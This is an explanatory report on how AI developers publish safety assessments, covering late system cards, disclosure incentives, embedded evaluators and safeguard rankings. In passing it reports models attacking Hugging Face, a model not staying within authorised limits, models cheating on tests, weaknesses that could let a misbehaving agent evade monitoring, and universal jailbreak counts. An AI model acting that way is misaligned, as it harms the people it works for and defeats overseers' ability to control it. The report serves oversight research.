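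Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. If she is right, developers should have more to gain from publishing safety assessments, and the next count could show whether they publish more.

### Missing and late reports in 2025

American developers also published safety reports late or not at all in 2025, before any state required them to publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card.

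Fortune's *Elon Musk's xAI's newest model, Grok 4, is missing a key safety report* notes that xAI signed commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no testing. He said it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but gave no details of the results.

His statement makes Grok 4 a useful test of unravelling. Readers now knew that xAI had results, so in theory they should have assumed the worst. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless", but he worked for a rival and wasn't a customer choosing a chatbot. xAI did publish a model card in August. Criticism may have contributed to that decision, although the company may have planned to publish all along.

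A report published weeks after release can come too late to inform decisions about using the model. If Grok's customers upgraded as quickly as Anthropic's did to Claude 4 Sonnet, many chose the model before they could read about its risks. Late reports also seem common in China, where 22 of the 31 published results appeared after launch, according to SemiAnalysis.

All three American companies now face stricter rules. Under SB 53, none of them could lawfully repeat the Grok 4 launch in California. Their current practice varies:

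- OpenAI now publishes cards for some models that are not its most capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers harmful content, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and health questions. Its November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol also has a section on how it uses the models internally, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.
- Google has published cards for both larger and smaller models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns developers' reports into trading cards for easy comparison, includes Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash.
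- xAI still had major gaps in its risk disclosures in December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, which found the same of Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Under the EU's code, it also owes the European Commission a confidential report on each model the code covers.

The law can't have caused all of these changes, because OpenAI published its card for GPT-5 in August 2025, more than four months before SB 53 took effect. The law does more to ensure that some information is published than to improve what a card contains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads the cards closely, called OpenAI's April 2026 card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's in *GPT 5.5*. He was not confident that OpenAI's tests would detect a new dangerous capability.

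### OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI responded to criticism of its reporting by opening a Safety Evaluations Hub on May 14, 2025. Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that the company intended to update the hub alongside "major model updates". Engadget described the hub as an addition to system cards, which cover a model's safety only at launch.

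OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) compared the company's models on four kinds of test: harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and conflicts between instructions from different sources. It included some of the results that a system card for GPT-4.1 would have contained. A regularly updated table of this kind also makes it easier to notice when a company hasn't published results for a new model. OpenAI warned that the tests were only a subset of those it ran, and that it would replace tests that no longer distinguished between models.

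OpenAI appears to have moved most of this work elsewhere. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* still listed the hub among OpenAI's transparency tools in October 2025, but by September 2026 OpenAI's main safety page directed readers to a different site. OpenAI added new system cards and updates to *Deployment safety* that autumn, including an addition to the GPT-6 Luna card dated October 29.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still updates the original hub. An unofficial copy bears the launch date, but OpenAI may have changed the original since the copy was made. OpenAI does keep a collection of documents about individual models current. These documents give more detail than the hub did, but anyone comparing models has to gather the scores from separate documents, and those scores may not be comparable.

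### When a duty to publish discourages testing

Withholding test results becomes riskier once the law requires publication. Skipping tests then becomes more attractive, because a developer can't be made to publish a result it never obtained.

Suppose a developer doesn't yet know its score, and readers rate an untested model at 50. If the developer is free to keep bad results secret, it can run the test, publish any score above 50 and otherwise stay silent. Half the time it keeps its rating of 50, and half the time it publishes a score that averages 75. Its expected rating is:

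(½ × 50) + (½ × 75) = 62.5

Leaving aside the cost of publishing, the test is worth 12.5 points to the developer, or $2.5 million at $200,000 a point. If the law requires the developer to publish whatever it finds, its expected rating is only 50, so it would be paying for a test that earns it nothing. A publication requirement can therefore lead the developer to skip the test, which leaves both the developer and the public knowing less.

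The effect is stronger if a bad result has expensive consequences. In the earlier example, a four-week delay cost $1 billion. If a test has a one-in-20 chance of forcing such a delay, running it has an expected cost of $50 million, even if the test itself costs only $100,000. Any danger exists whether or not the developer runs the test, but the developer has to delay the model only if the test reveals it.

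Developers also have good reasons to test, since they want products that work and an accident could cost far more than a delay. A duty to publish is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from checking whether its agent deletes customers' files. It is more likely to discourage expensive tests for rare catastrophes, which customers seldom ask about.

Developers have tested less or hurried in a few documented cases, although none shows that a publication law was the cause. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index noted that Anthropic's latest round of risk assessment included no human uplift trial, which measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. These trials require recruiting and supervising volunteers, so cost or time could explain the omission. No state requirement to publish had yet taken effect.

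In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some OpenAI staff thought they had too little time to finish their tests, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The AI Track reported that OpenAI had also tested "near-final" versions of its o1 model without repeating the tests on the released version. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the later changes were minimal but that the company could have explained this more clearly. If the changes were minimal, repeating the tests would have revealed little, but readers had no way to check that they were.

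Fear of publication can also make employees less frank in their records, especially now that California is using OpenAI's disclosures against it in court. An engineer who finds a serious fault might describe it in a meeting instead of an email, or call a failed test a trial run. The company's safety staff would then have worse records and could miss faults they might otherwise have repaired.

A duty to test can remove the advantage of not testing if three conditions hold. The law or a regulator has to specify which danger the developer must test for, on which version of the model and to what standard. Someone outside the company has to be able to verify that the test took place. And the penalty for skipping the test has to exceed what the developer expects to lose from a bad result. Readers would then know that a developer that published nothing had either withheld a result or broken the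 law. In Dye's formula, *q* would be zero, so a developer with a bad result could not pass as one that had not tested.

Restaurant inspections and water sampling had this advantage because both were already compulsory before the results reached the public. But some water suppliers sampled strategically, so somebody still has to check how the tests are done.

SB 53 meets these conditions only partly, because each large developer writes its own framework. A company can leave an unwelcome test out of its framework, though it can't quietly skip one it has promised there. A law also can't require a good test for a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

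Requiring developers to test their models does little to make engineers record the results frankly. Requiring developers to keep the automatic logs of a test would help more, because the logs contain the model's original answers, whereas an engineer chooses the words in a summary.

### Whether secrecy will grow with the stakes

Developers may disclose less as their models become more dangerous. An honest report on a mildly risky model does its developer little harm. But if a model might help someone start a pandemic, or might escape its developer's control, an honest report could lead a government to halt the project. The developer then has much more to gain from understating the risk, especially if it believes a rival is only weeks behind.

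The developer would also have more audiences to worry about. Its own government might impose new rules, foreign governments might see a military threat, and its staff might refuse to continue. Rapid progress could make outside checks harder even if nobody intends to mislead. Developers would have more research secrets to protect, so more of their conclusions would rest on evidence that outsiders can't see. Critics would have less time to examine a report before the model could do harm. Companies may also let AI systems write the reports when those systems can produce plausible text but can't notice what is missing.

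Higher stakes also make withholding results more suspicious. Governments, rival developers and independent experts would have more reason to demand them, and Bertomeu and colleagues' work implies that fear of very bad outcomes can push companies to disclose despite the disadvantages. AI systems could also make testing more thorough by repeating experiments and reading far more of a model's answers than people could.

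The record so far doesn't show companies becoming steadily more secretive. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos, although it had decided not to release the model to the public because of its hacking ability and gave it only to cybersecurity firms so that they could repair important software (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*). A company trying only to keep its results secret would have published nothing about a model the public couldn't buy. Colville points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed security incidents involving their agents, although no federal law guaranteed that the public would hear about them.

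These examples are weaker evidence against the forecast than they seem. A card describing extraordinary hacking skill also advertises the company's technology. OpenAI explained its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A harder test would be whether a developer publishes an embarrassing result that nobody else could have discovered and that gives officials a reason to stop its most valuable project.

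The forecast is most plausible for models that developers use only internally. Outsiders can't test these models, customers don't expect a card for them, and under SB 53 developers send the risk summaries to a state office instead of the public. A developer would find it much harder to withhold results about a model on sale, because any researcher can attack the model and its release triggers a legal duty to report.

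## What changed after findings were published, compared with confidential reporting

A developer sometimes repairs a fault soon after an outside assessor finds it, and the public may later read about both. This doesn't prove that publication made anyone safer, because the developer might have acted just as quickly on a private report. To judge whether publication made a difference, it helps to know whether the developer changed a safeguard or practice, whether it acted before or after the finding became public, and whether a confidential report would have been enough.

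A developer may fix a problem before the findings are published because it expects bad headlines. A fix made before publication can therefore show that public criticism wasn't necessary, but not that the developer would have made the fix if the findings were going to stay secret permanently.

### Repairs that followed private findings

In March 2026 David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get about the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as an employee. Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses that could have helped a misbehaving agent escape notice.

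METR (2026) gave Anthropic a confidential 26-page report and showed a redacted version to only some of its own staff. Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours of its discovery, and METR announced in March that the company had patched some of the others. In May, METR published fuller findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. At least some repairs therefore came before the detailed publication, and a private report seems to have been enough to prompt them.

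This was a favourable case for confidential reporting, because a company that invites someone to attack its systems presumably wants to know what they find. A reluctant developer might have ignored the report. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public account describes no formal procedure for taking the matter further if Anthropic had refused to act.

Publication may have encouraged another developer to let in outside researchers. METR used its announcement to invite other developers to arrange similar exercises, and OpenAI hosted one four months later. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring from July 21 to August 11. OpenAI may have agreed for other reasons, but the published example showed that a rival had let outsiders in without obvious harm to its business.

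The two researchers found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, on October 22. OpenAI said it had by then patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had not verified the patches. OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring during their visit, so it might have removed some of the weaknesses even without the review.

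The same uncertainty surrounded GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Before the launch, AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that other outside testers confirmed the final version blocked all the verified serious cyber jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not test the final version properly. OpenAI did not need public criticism to make the repair. Publication mattered because customers learned from it that AISI, the best-placed outside tester, could not confirm that the repair worked.

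### The Hugging Face reports and a withheld model

OpenAI made larger changes after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, but the published findings can't have caused most of them. OpenAI and two non-profits, METR and Redwood, published their reports on August 26. METR and Redwood had investigated the models' behaviour at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not question the model involved or see infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

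On August 18, after the attack became public but before the detailed findings did, OpenAI announced stronger monitoring, alignment and security for its frontier models in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also temporarily slowed model development and said that the incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A confidential investigation might have led to the same technical repairs, since OpenAI held most of the evidence itself. It is less clear that OpenAI would have slowed its research if the attack had stayed secret. By August 18 the company had faced weeks of press coverage and a letter from 15 state attorneys general. This is evidence that publicity about an accident can put pressure on a developer, but much weaker evidence that publishing a safety assessment before anything has gone wrong would do so.

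After the August reports, Sam Altman also promised in September to give independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic, and that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary accord with the White House. The August reports may have contributed to these changes by showing that outsiders could do useful work inside OpenAI, but Anthropic's pledge, the accord and California's investigation also put pressure on OpenAI to make them.

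OpenAI's most expensive known response to a safety test followed internal testing rather than a published result. On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI apparently acted on its own staff's findings alone.

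Expected publicity could still have influenced the decision. If OpenAI had released the model, SB 53 would have required it to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and California was already investigating its earlier conduct. Executives might have judged the same test result less serious under less outside scrutiny. OpenAI's internal records might show how much the executives discussed outside reactions, but those records are not public.

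### Public rankings of safeguards

A public ranking should put more pressure on a developer than a long report does, because it names the weakest models and anyone can understand it. On July 29, 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, ranked four leading models by how well their safeguards resisted known jailbreak techniques. It tried 1,500 attacks on each model in five areas, including biological weapons and hacking. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

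| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,200 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The weaker models could also have been fixed, since FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques that other developers had learned to block. If a ranking alone could make companies improve, this one should have, yet neither Google nor xAI appears to have announced a repair in response. Either company may have strengthened its safeguards without announcing it. But FAR.AI had sent its findings to all four developers before publication, so even a prompt repair might have resulted from the private warning.

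In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 tests. Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best at resisting hidden instructions. Attackers given 15 attempts took control of them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

FAR.AI should not be credited with Google's good result, because it tested an older Gemini model, and tested whether users could get dangerous help from it rather than whether a third party could hijack it. Google and xAI did badly on another Gray Swan test, which measures how often a model cheats to get a high score. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and Grok 4.7 50.9%, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

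Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety, but it is too new to have had a measurable effect. Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Gray Swan sells its services to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings. A low-ranked developer could still cite these connections to dismiss its score.

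The tracker will be most informative if Gray Swan keeps some tests unchanged, so that readers can compare xAI's next model with Grok 4.7 on the same scenarios.

### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index publicly scores AI companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score out of 100 rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

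The rise shows that attention from a scorer can make companies disclose more. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, instead of relying on what was already public, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Much of the improvement came from companies answering this direct request, not from customers or investors reacting to the first year's scores.

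The fall is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators substantially in 2025 and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Newcomers with low scores, such as xAI with 14, pulled down the average. But they can't explain why scores also fell at companies that the researchers had rated before:

| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
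| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

Anthropic and Mistral did not submit reports in 2025, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves and may have found less. Stricter or different indicators could account for some of the other falls in scores. The clearest evidence of a retreat comes from disclosures that companies stopped making. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

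The five large developers in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored near the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If so, a safety ranking might lead the worst developer to catch up with the others but give the leaders no reason to go further.

The index measures how much companies disclose about subjects such as the origin of their training data and their rules for users. It does not measure safety, so IBM's record score of 95 doesn't show that its models were the hardest to misuse. Disclosure has both risen and fallen under public scoring, so publishing scores every year doesn't guarantee steady progress even in disclosure.

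### Who should receive a finding

An evaluator can report a fault to the developer alone, to a government, or to the public. It can also tell the developer first and publish the fault only if the developer fails to fix it.

| Option | Who can press for a repair | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to the developer | The developer's staff and directors | Fast and detailed | Outsiders don't know if the developer ignores it |
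| Confidential report to government | Officials | Officials see the evidence without attackers seeing it too | Depends on the officials' skill, powers and fairness |
| Publication only of unrepaired faults | The evaluator, then the public | Gives the developer a direct reward for repairing a fault | Somebody has to verify the repair |
| Public summary | Customers, journalists and legislators | Reveals the main conclusions with limited risk | Readers can't check the evidence |
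| Full public report | All of these and rival experts | Experts can test the reasoning and learn from the fault | May expose secrets or weaknesses, so developers may refuse access |

Reporting to government has already affected releases in the United States, although the process is secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. In it, he told a group led by the National Security Agency to create a framework under which developers voluntarily give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret. Days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its model assessments.

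In the following two months, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected users for two weeks before releasing it more widely, and an export control order made Anthropic's frontier models unavailable for 19 days. Both interruptions were bigger than any that a published test score is known to have caused. A government that receives findings confidentially can evidently change what a developer does, but outsiders cannot tell whether test results justified these decisions or whether the decisions made anyone safer.

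De Mooy accepts that test methods may need to stay classified. She argues that the government could still publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, annual figures on the number of reviews and their outcomes, and a prompt notice with reasons whenever it restricts a model. Attackers would learn little from this, but Congress and developers could see whether officials treated similar models alike, which they cannot do while the criteria are secret.

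Publishing only unrepaired faults, as the US audit regulator does with its criticisms of a firm's quality control, can give a developer a stronger reason to repair a fault than full publication does. In an invented example, a repair costs $15 million and saves the developer $2 million in later problems, for a net cost of $13 million. Bad publicity would cost it $20 million if the fault were still there, and $8 million if readers learned of it after the repair. Under full publication, the repair would reduce the cost of bad publicity by $12 million, which is less than the repair's net cost. If only unrepaired faults were published, the repair would avoid the whole $20 million, so the developer would save money by making it.

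| Rule | What the developer gains by repairing | Does it pay $15 million? |
|---|---|---|
| The finding stays confidential | $2 million | No |
| The evaluator publishes it in either case | $2 million + ($20 million − $8 million) = $14 million | No |
| The evaluator publishes it only if unrepaired | $2 million + $20 million = $22 million | Yes |
| As above, but a false claim of repair has only a 50% chance of discovery | $2 million + (50% × $20 million) = $12 million | No |

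Full publication causes a developer some embarrassment even if it fixes the problem, so it has less to gain from the repair than under conditional publication, where findings are published only if the problem isn't fixed by a deadline. But conditional publication works only if evaluators can check the repair, and they could not do so in the reviews of OpenAI's monitoring and GPT-5.5's safeguards. A contract for conditional publication should therefore guarantee a second test before the deadline.

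Conditional publication also gives developers less reason to avoid faults, since they can escape publicity by repairing whatever an evaluator finds. Other developers may never learn about a fault they share. An evaluator could reduce both problems by publishing a general description some months after the repair, though developers would again face some embarrassment.

### Candour and exposure

Confidentiality makes it easier for evaluators and staff to write plainly, especially about weaknesses that still exist. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell on-site evaluators things they would not put in a formal document, including concerns they haven't raised with management. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere when evaluators are present.

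A confidential report can still end up in court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer's lawyers may therefore discourage frank writing even in reports that nobody plans to publish. Promising staff that a report will stay private helps only if they believe the promise and do not fear punishment for speaking to outsiders.

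Thezvi writes that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. He doesn't judge whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, employees who saw them may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, whether or not the evaluator intends to publish it.

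The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason not to publish working methods, but a much weaker reason not to publish results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry group, reports scores but withholds the exact prompts, templates and code. The group reserved the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and consulted companies before publication. Customers can use the scores to compare models, while attackers learn little from them beyond which model is weakest.

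Readers of a redacted report must trust that nobody removed an embarrassing finding along with the dangerous details. An independent expert who has seen both versions can help. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's public *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* discussed the redactions and the quality of the evidence. Readers no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone, though they still had to trust METR.

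### Release dates and the calendar

Most published assessments appear with a new model, when staff have the least time to write them. A company in a hurry to launch will press its safety team to finish whatever the law requires by the release date, even if the work suffers. Apollo Research, for example, had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. If legislators add more requirements to each release, the work will likely become more hurried.

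Assessments published at release also don't cover the period when a model is in use only inside the company, as in the Hugging Face attack. A developer that expects an awkward report at launch could even keep a powerful model in-house for longer to avoid it, and the danger would remain.

A report every three months would give evaluators a predictable deadline. It could also cover internal models, as the confidential summaries that developers send to California already do.

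Quarterly reports would sometimes come too late for customers. If releases are spread evenly through the quarter, the next report comes an average of about 45 days after a model's release, and sometimes nearly three months after. By then many customers would already have upgraded. A developer should therefore still publish its basic safeguard results at launch, and leave the slower work on internal risks, disputed evidence and repairs to the quarterly report.

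A quarterly report also covers only the models that existed when the evaluators looked. The next model may be more dangerous, so the safeguards need to be strong enough for anything the developer expects to build before the following report. A given safety margin runs out sooner when progress is faster. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, three months now brings about as much change as six months did then.

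### Quarterly reports by embedded evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work inside each frontier developer continuously and publish a report at least every quarter. The report would cover what the evaluators examined and found, their evidence, the main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would publish a plan for responding. Serious concerns would go to a senior safety official, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if nobody else resolved them.

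The developer could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that merely made it look bad. Evaluators would decide the final wording and tell readers if a redaction affected their conclusions. These terms would make selective reporting much harder than it is in a system card. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had the final say over what its system cards included from outside testers' reports, and that testers needed its approval to publish findings from pre-release work.

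Charnock and colleagues also discuss a clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, though the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. They think the clause might persuade more developers to take part, but they recommend against it.

A veto would do less damage if readers always learned that a developer had used it, because the developer could not then pretend it had never run the test. But a developer whose system has a serious fault might still prefer suspicion to a detailed account of the danger. A veto also weakens the evaluators' position throughout the assessment, because they may soften a finding to stop the developer from blocking the whole report.

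By December 2026 no regular quarterly report of this kind appeared to have been published. The embedded assessments completed so far gave developers considerable control over what the public saw:

- In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work and its terms.
- In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, the evaluators could not independently disclose what the company had redacted.
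- In METR's autumn study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact anything. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep this evidence confidential, since it included details of how the company trains its models. Anthropic also gave METR about 15 interviews with staff and extensive internal data, access it might have refused under stricter publication terms. But outsiders have to take METR's most important conclusions largely on trust, much as they do with a developer's own report.

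OpenAI's November agreements improve on these terms in some respects. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and has promised two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that.

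The other three agreements offer the public less. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), but OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and that they will have much less access than an employee. If he is right, even excellent assessments could leave the most useful question for regulators unanswered.

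### A study that could isolate the effect of publication

None of these cases shows what a developer would have done if an evaluator had handled the same fault differently. An experiment could. Evaluators would look for faults in several developers' safeguards and report every one privately to the developer. They would then assign each fault at random to one of three groups, and tell the developer which:

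- The evaluator will keep the fault confidential.
- The evaluator will publish a general description after 90 days, whatever the developer does.
- The evaluator will publish a general description after 90 days only if the fault remains.

On day 90, before anything is published, testers who don't know the group assignments would repeat the original attacks and try new variants, since a developer might block only the exact attack it had seen. Any difference between the groups then would come from developers expecting publication, because they would all have received the same private information. A second round of tests on day 180 would show whether developers made further repairs after people had read the published results.

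The experiment would need many faults. Suppose developers repaired 60% of the confidential ones within 90 days, and the prospect of publication raised this to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about this many faults in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 79

Three groups would require about 240 faults. If publication raised the repair rate only to 70%, each group would need about 350. FAR.AI found nearly 700 universal jailbreaks in two models, but one repair might block dozens of them. Researchers would have to assign all jailbreaks with a common cause to the same group and count them as one fault, so they would probably need several rounds of testing and more than two developers to find enough faults.

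Developers might also move engineers from the confidential faults to the ones that would become public. The experiment would then seem to show a benefit from publication even if the total number of repairs stayed the same. To check for this, researchers could vary the share of faults they planned to publish in each round. If publication helped, developers would repair more faults overall in rounds where that share was larger.

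Evaluators could run this experiment on publicly available models without the developers' permission, because they already decide what to publish about those models. They would have to leave out any fault too dangerous to describe even in general terms. For internal models they would need the developer's consent, and the developers most willing to give it might be the ones that repair faults promptly anyway.

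The experiment would measure repairs to safeguards, which are frequent and fairly cheap. Decisions to withhold a model, such as OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, are too rare to study this way. Investigators would have to examine them one at a time, using internal records of what executives knew, when they knew it, and whether they expected the public to find out.
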